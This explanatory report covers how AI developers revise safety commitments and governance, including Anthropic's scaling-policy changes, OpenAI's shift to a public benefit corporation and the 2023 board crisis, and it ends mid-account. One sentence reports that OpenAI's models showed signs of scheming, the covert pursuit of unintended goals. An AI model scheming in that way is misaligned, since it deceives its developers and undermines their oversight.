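# How AI developers revise their safety commitments, charters and governance structures

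## What AI companies promise and why they revise it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have published promises about how they will develop those systems and who will control them. Some promises address dangers, such as a promise to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. Others cover which uses a company will refuse to support, or who will have the final say over its decisions. The companies made most of these promises voluntarily and have since rewritten many of them.

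A commitment is a public statement in which a company binds itself to a practice. The verb usually shows how strictly the company is bound, from "must", which leaves little room, to "may", which leaves it free to do nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing the decision to pause development.

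Companies revise three kinds of document or arrangement. The newest is the safety framework, a published policy on how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the change as part of the policy's most significant update yet. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

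Charters and use rules are older and shorter. A charter is a founding statement of purpose, and a use rule names applications that a company will not build or sell. Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list in February 2025.

Ownership and board structures determine who can overrule whom. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, later set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and in October 2025 turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. People put more faith in structures than in policies partly because changing a company's legal form takes at least a shareholder vote, while a company can rewrite a policy on its website in an afternoon. The law may not justify that much faith.

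### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. The statute assigns no weights to these interests. A director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public who thinks an AI company has betrayed its purpose cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only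 stockholders can, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a private company worth $300 billion, 2% is $6 billion. PBC law therefore lets directors put the mission ahead of profit but gives outsiders almost no way to make them do so. Delaware also made PBC status easier to remove in 2020, when it cut the vote required from two-thirds of the outstanding shares to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) adds that a company can require a larger vote in its certificate of incorporation.

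### If-then commitments, pauses and escape clauses

Most of the argument about safety frameworks concerns if-then commitments, which take the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place." Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained its logic in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

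In Karnofsky's worked example, the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and he sets the threshold at roughly a one-in-ten chance of success. The "then" is that the company may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract such help. The company must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

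A rule that requires safeguards only once a model has a dangerous capability appeals to people who disagree about when, or whether, that will happen. Developers must add the safeguards next year if the capability arrives then, but they have agreed to little more than some testing if it never does.

The "if" is hard to establish because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Companies use easier proxies, such as questions about biology, and leave a margin for error. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that testing would flag a model before it became dangerous.

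A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or delay release if the required safeguards are not ready. Without one, a company that falls behind on safeguards has missed a deadline but has not committed to pausing.

An escape clause loosens the commitment if competitors do not match it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reproduces METR's original wording, which set demanding terms. A developer could carry on if it believed that rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted every other remedy, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The clause was also meant to serve as a warning, so the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version was narrower still and referred to an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

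Stelling and colleagues point out that when several companies tie their standards to each other, one company lowering its safeguards lowers the baseline for the rest. They also cite a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one. Both points are right, and they conflict in nearly every revision of a safety framework.

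### Why companies break early promises

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to follow when it is due to be carried out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic treatment. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain and announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, levees will be the sensible choice, so they build on the flood plain, and the army engineers then build the levees.

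Their second example, patents, is closer to an AI pledge. Society gains by promising inventors a monopoly because the promise encourages them to invent. Once an invention exists, the promise has had that effect, and society would do better to let everyone copy the invention.

The mathematics is short. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policymaker's choices in two periods, x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does in those periods, and S the value of the outcome. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how other people respond. A policymaker who chooses π₂ afresh in the second period takes x₁ as settled, and picks the π₂ at which

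(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, sets a longer sum to zero. It has the same two terms plus a third:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the value of what people did earlier because they expected π₂. For an AI company, x₁ is the decisions people made because they believed the company would pause: a researcher took a job, a customer signed a contract and an official held off on regulating. By the time the pause is due, those decisions have already been made, so the term drops out of the calculation. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker departs from the plan even though it is benevolent, well informed and has not changed its goals.

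A hypothetical company, Alder, shows how a developer might weigh a commitment to pause. The commitment brings Alder recruits, contracts and goodwill worth $1 billion, and Alder estimates a one-in-five chance that it will ever have to pause. Two years later, its new model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. Breaking the commitment would cost Alder $3 billion through staff departures, lost contracts and closer scrutiny, while the cost of pausing depends on its nearest rival.

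| Alder's costs, in $ billions | Rival also pauses | Rival does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost by pausing | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Public harm avoided, as Alder values it | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Net cost of pausing | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Cost of breaking the promise | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cheaper course | Pause | Break the promise |

Two rows change when there is a rival. If Alder pauses, it permanently loses customers, and the pause prevents less harm because the rival releases a similar model anyway. A company that cares about the public can therefore reach the same answer as one that does not. The fourth row may also change, because if the rival has already dropped a similar promise, Alder's breach will look less shocking and do it less harm.

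Even if Alder foresees all this on the day of signing and knows that it will break its promise, it still pays to sign. The promise brings in $1 billion, and its expected cost is one-fifth of $3 billion, or $0.6 billion. A company's promise is therefore weak evidence that the company will keep it, unless the people relying on the promise have done the same calculation.

Alder would keep its word only if breaking it cost more than $5.8 billion or if its rival were bound too. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* draws the general lesson from Kydland and Prescott that rules work by making announcements credible. In the flood-plain case, the rule is a law against building there. California now allows fines when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million per violation, which would add 0.001 to the fourth row.

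An escape clause weakens a promise, but including one is more honest than making a pledge the company expects to break, provided that people have noticed the clause. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's clause was in a footnote and that many readers thought the commitment to pause was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast.

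Alder can also avoid acting on its commitment by deciding that the model has not crossed the threshold, an option the table omits. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, since the opposite finding would have required a pause or a slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But when crossing a threshold would require a major sacrifice, it is harder for a company to judge honestly whether the model has crossed it, and outsiders will find that pressure much harder to see than a broken promise.

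### Why early rules need correction

AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks knowing that they did not yet understand the problem, unlike the policymaker Kydland and Prescott assume. Anthropic described its 2023 policy as "building the airplane while flying it". It declined to define safeguards for models several generations away because it thought the definitions would almost certainly not last. Instead, it promised to write the rules for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour could look ill-conceived after a year or two.

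Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, notes that when OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, the newest model available to the public was GPT-4. Within about a year, OpenAI's later models had shown signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend, which the framework did not cover. A company that left its 2023 text unchanged to keep its promises would have been ignoring a new danger.

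Thresholds have also proved less clear than developers hoped. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out. Poorly targeted rules can also do harm. Karnofsky worries that the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from ordinary security work, and that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

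These are good reasons to revise, but they do not all support the same revision. A developer has reason to add a risk that its policy omits, and to respond to a blurry threshold by writing better tests or acting early when in doubt. Anthropic acted early in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards without proof that it needed them. Neither problem alone justifies removing the consequence. Anthropic justified that change by arguing that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Those arguments belong in Alder's right-hand column.

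### Adaptation and reversal

A revision to a commitment is an adaptation if it serves the commitment's original purpose better given new knowledge or conditions, and a reversal if it gives up what the commitment was meant to secure. A company can loosen a rule without reversing the commitment, for example by dropping a useless test. One new version of a policy can contain both adaptations and reversals.

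It is hard to say what the original purpose was. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, which were meant to spur work on safeguards, try out ideas for regulation and build agreement about the risks. On that account, dropping the pause commitment may well be an adaptation. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* had called the same commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy. It is fairer to judge a revision against the purpose the company published when it asked for the public's trust. Authors' later recollections are also evidence, but weaker, because by then they have a revision to defend.

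"New conditions" also needs a careful definition, because the term could cover both a rival that refuses to pause and a larger revenue forecast. If any change in what a company stands to gain or lose could turn a broken promise into an adaptation, no revision would count as a reversal. A revision is an adaptation only if the new commitment still serves the purpose of the old one.

Five questions help to sort the cases.

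1. What changed, and in which direction? The answer has to come from comparing the two texts, clause by clause. A move from "will" to "may" can matter more than a new chapter.

2. Did the company announce the change? Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. The share of material changes that a company's own account fails to identify is its silent revision rate.

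3. What reason did the company give, and does the evidence support it? A reason can be true and still not justify the particular change, as with the blurry thresholds.

4. Did the change come before or after the promise became costly? Karnofsky argues that an early, principled revision sends a better signal than one at the last possible moment. That is plausible. But Anthropic's leadership already thought it reasonably likely that its models would reach the demanding thresholds within two years, and a company can act on a cost it sees coming as readily as on one that has arrived.

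5. What replaced the commitment, and who could have stopped the change? A replacement may be stronger, weaker or simply different, as when a company gives up a promise to act and offers a promise to report. As for who could have stopped it, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. A right to be consulted is not a veto.

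## OpenAI's move from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Between 2015 and 2025, OpenAI went from a charity without investors to a company worth about $500 billion, in which the charity holds roughly a quarter of the shares. Each time its leaders changed the structure, they gave much the same reason, that advanced AI costs far more than donors will give, and said the mission had not changed.

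| Arrangement | Who controlled the business | What investors could earn | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's board | Nothing, as it had only donors | Research free of any need for financial return |
| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | At most 100 times their money in the first round | Computing and staff would cost billions |
| Plan of December 2024, later withdrawn | The board of a new PBC, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | Returns on ordinary shares | More capital, and a richer nonprofit |
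| PBC, announced May 2025 and completed October 2025 | A PBC board that the nonprofit appoints | Returns on ordinary shares, without a cap | Hundreds of billions for computing, and a simpler structure |

### The nonprofit and its Charter

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders and its board answered to no investor. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the mission wording from OpenAI's annual US tax filings. In 2016 OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

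OpenAI's nonprofit form later gave two state officials power over the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and states that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Its most unusual commitment is that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this commitment because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but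 a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI, and to assist it instead, is unusual for a company and easy to avoid keeping. OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI. It would have a strong incentive to decide that a rival that was ahead did not qualify.

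### The capped-profit company

By March 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, and it created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, says Microsoft's cap was also 100 times its investment. But Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

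The nonprofit's board kept control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the company, and only those without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. The nonprofit had the right to govern AGI, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

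Altman said in 2020 that profits needed a limit because a company that built AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything humanity could ever reach. He said that was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and legal advocates, later quoted the remark against the company.

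OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the arrangement as the world changed, while remaining committed "legally and personally" to the mission. A new structure was therefore not in itself a breach of that commitment. It should be judged by whether it still secured a board that put the mission ahead of investors and a public claim on the profits if AGI proved enormously valuable, as the old structure had.

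### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI kept its capped-profit structure after the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back, but the fundraising that followed brought that structure to an end. According to Ebrahim, investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a business with ordinary, uncapped shares.

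OpenAI announced its plan that December. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes the nonprofit under this plan as a minority shareholder, with no oversight role beyond the rights attached to its shares.

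OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article. Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago doubted that OpenAI needed to restructure to raise money, since investors who could make 100 times their original stake already had a strong incentive. He thought the real aim was to escape the mandate to benefit humanity. The 2024 funding terms show that investors wanted the caps on their returns removed, but not that OpenAI had no other way to raise the money, let alone that investors needed the nonprofit to lose control.

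Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the two offices. Jennings's office used the word "prompting" to describe its role.

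The same announcement ended the profit cap. Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world of many great AGI companies. But a cap of 100 times the investment costs an investor nothing until returns pass it, so if competition were going to hold returns down, nobody would need the cap removed. Obsolete infers that investors now saw a real chance of reaching it. In OpenAI's defense, later rounds probably had lower caps, which would take effect sooner, and rivals could offer investors ordinary shares. That only explains why the cap had made it harder to attract investors. The danger Altman described in 2020, that one group of investors would own the proceeds of AGI, remains even when several companies are trying to build it.

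### Who owns OpenAI now

In September 2025, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, put the nonprofit's future stake at more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). The restructuring closed on 28 October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

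Whether the Foundation got a good price depends on how well OpenAI does. Press reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's old equity at about 2%, on top of its right to all profits above the caps. By that figure, the Foundation is much better off if OpenAI is only a very successful company. At a $500 billion valuation, 2% would be worth $10 billion, and the stake it received is worth $130 billion. But the Foundation is much worse off if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. Obsolete works through an estimate, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models, in which AGI makes the company worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before any dilution. The caps were meant for this second case, so removing them reverses their original purpose, even if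 26% looks generous today.

As partial compensation, the Foundation holds a warrant that will give it additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had argued that a fair exchange would leave the nonprofit with more than half the company. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth, while the Foundation's job includes deciding when to slow down.

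The nonprofit also lost its claim to govern AGI. Under the earlier agreement, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology would have ended once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Microsoft now has access through 2032 to OpenAI's models, including any human-level system.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware each agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring, but neither endorsed it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a 28-paragraph agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October, sets out California's conditions. Delaware issued its Statement of No Objection the next day on closely matching terms.

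The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N. While the nonprofit holds them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. The memorandum describes the nonprofit's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, which checked the PBC's certificate of incorporation, found that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, nine-tenths of all the other shares would have to vote for it. That is unlikely for now, but becomes more likely each time OpenAI sells new shares to someone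 else. The nonprofit's board may also decide to give up the Class N shares.

The terms on safety are much stricter than ordinary PBC law, which requires directors to balance profit against the public benefit. Under OpenAI's certificate, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide "safety and security issues". The memorandum does not define these issues, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

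The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the applicable risk thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a PBC director but can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives the same information as its members. The committee's other members may sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

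The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice. These provisions give the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto a change.

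If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, though the memorandum specifies no penalty. The agreement has no expiry date, but the two parties can end it by written consent, so a future attorney general could release OpenAI from every term. The state may have more power through a legal duty that predates the agreement, which the nonprofit's directors owe to the mission and the public. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could therefore intervene if the nonprofit's directors kept PBC directors who were undermining the mission, or allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The state would need good information to know that this had happened. OpenAI has agreed to make senior PBC staff available to California every quarter and nonprofit directors twice a year, and to publish an annual report on its progress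 towards the mission.

### Overlapping boards

The case that the attorneys general improved the deal is clearest in comparison with the December 2024 plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have had no say over safety, and the states' power over charities would no longer have reached the business. Under the deal reached ten months later, the nonprofit could appoint the company's directors and stop its releases. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the outcome was better than he had expected. Not For Private Gain, which had urged the attorneys general to block the deal, called it a substantial improvement on the original proposal but said it did not advance the charitable mission.

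The objection to these powers is that the people who hold them would be using them on themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Ebrahim finds it hard to see how they might oversee themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them were loyal to the PBC first, the power to appoint and remove directors would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. There is some basis for this suspicion, since the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly because of a hostile bid from Elon Musk.

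The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Altman cannot, because he is an employee. Obsolete cites research by two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, on potential conflicts of interest involving Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who run businesses that are OpenAI customers or stand to gain from its commercial activity.

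Ebrahim overstates one part of the criticism. He writes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only 26% of the stock, but its control comes from the Class N shares and does not depend on the size of its stake. His comparison to Health Net, a Californian nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company in 1992, is more convincing. Californian regulators made Health Net transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation. OpenAI's arrangement does not include a separate foundation with its own directors.

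The overlap between the boards is a smaller legal problem for safety decisions than for others. On safety questions, the seven directors owe the same duty on both boards, because the PBC's certificate requires them to consider only the mission. On pricing, lobbying or fundraising, they must weigh stockholders' interests as PBC directors but put the mission first as Foundation directors. In practice, safety and commercial questions are hard to separate. Bringing a launch forward by a month can look like a purely commercial decision even when it cuts testing short, and directors who spend most of their time on the company's growth may not ask about the testing. The attorneys general required annual training on these divided duties, which is a weak remedy. They also required a second director to leave the PBC's board within a year of the deal, by 28 October 2026. In June, OpenAI described that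 step as still to come. After it, six of the eight directors will still serve on both boards.

The attorneys general preserved legal powers of control that the nonprofit was about to lose, but they did much less to ensure that anyone would be willing to use those powers against the company's wishes.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. He alleged that they had breached a charitable trust by misusing money given for a charitable purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of aiding them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and have more than $130 billion paid to the nonprofit.

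OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had come with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that a nonprofit board still ran the organisation. They said Musk had pushed for a for-profit entity, had left after failing to gain control of it, and had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, CBS News reported in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

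On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury did not accept Musk's testimony that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023.

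Musk, who is quoted in that article's headline, is correct on this point. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case, explains that the verdict form told jurors to skip the remaining questions once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise. Time limits are awkward for claims of this kind because OpenAI changed in stages over several years, and a donor who tolerates the early stages may run out of time to sue before the most important one happens.

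The case is not over. Musk said he would appeal, but a party normally cannot do so until the court has resolved every claim, and several remain. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, the court had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The remaining claims mostly concern competition law and the relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft. The judge has expressed doubts about them, given what she called "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller argument before ruling. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI deny. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. An appeal that reached the Ninth Circuit in 2026 is from a separate lawsuit over trade secrets, according to International Business Times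 Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

### The Charter and the mission statement today

In June 2026 OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. By then OpenAI also had a newer statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found nothing in the new one about stepping aside for a rival. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The passage doesn't specify what conditions would require this, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

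Altman also promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". He does not explain how the five principles relate to the Charter, or whether the 2018 promise still guides the company. Five weeks later, OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda by stating that these five principles guide its work.

The attorneys general had tried to prevent this sort of drift. California's memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, which would make it hard for OpenAI to take the Charter down. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this requirement one of the key concessions. However, *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not there. Changes to the Charter are also not among those that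 require 21 days' notice. OpenAI can keep the Charter published while making its decisions by the newer list.

OpenAI has changed the mission statement in its tax filings several times. According to Willison's comparison of the filings, OpenAI dropped its wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" in 2018. In 2021 it changed its aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying it. In 2022 it changed "benefits humanity" to "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, cut the statement to one sentence: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

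Ebrahim treats the loss of "safely" as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety, but the deletion is weak evidence for that. The word had been there only since 2022, and the new sentence repeats the mission as the Charter states it. Elsewhere in the same filing, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the company still writes of building AI "that safely benefits humanity". The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more telling. OpenAI had kept that phrase in every filing from 2016 to 2023, but it would have been difficult to defend after the company gave its investors ordinary shares.

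Ebrahim argues more convincingly that it is hard to hold a board accountable for neglecting safety when the mission does not mention it. The rule that directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions only partly solves this. It keeps profit out of the decision, but a director who sincerely believed that humanity benefits most from getting powerful AI quickly could vote for a risky release and still comply.

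### What a stock listing would alter

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a stock listing, though it had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

A listing would not by itself end the nonprofit's control, because the Class N shares would still appoint the board. If OpenAI sold new shares and the Foundation bought none, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink, making it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. A listing would also let far more stockholders sue over the balance between profit and purpose, because the minimum stake needed to sue would fall from 2% of the company, or about $17 billion at the March valuation, to $2 million.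 Those suits could come from investors who think OpenAI is neglecting its mission or from investors who think it is giving the mission too much weight.

By September Altman had become more reluctant to take OpenAI public. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* reports him saying that OpenAI would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its increasingly capable models, because going public before then might push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation already forbids its directors from putting those expectations first, but Altman apparently doubts that this clause alone would withstand the pressure of a public listing. OpenAI was then seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also have expectations of the company.

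## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023, two years before the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power over the company to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board had full legal authority throughout, but within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

### From 17 to 22 November 2023

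Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three, who were independent and held no shares, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor, even Microsoft, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Microsoft could veto some other decisions, including changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution, according to court filings reviewed by GeekWire.

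On the evening of 16 November, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that they were about to make her interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the plan from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. At noon the next day, the board told Altman he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. The board gave no examples. It also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay at the company, and he resigned within hours.

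By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman. On Sunday the board refused to take him back and replaced Murati, who had been pushing for his return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them.

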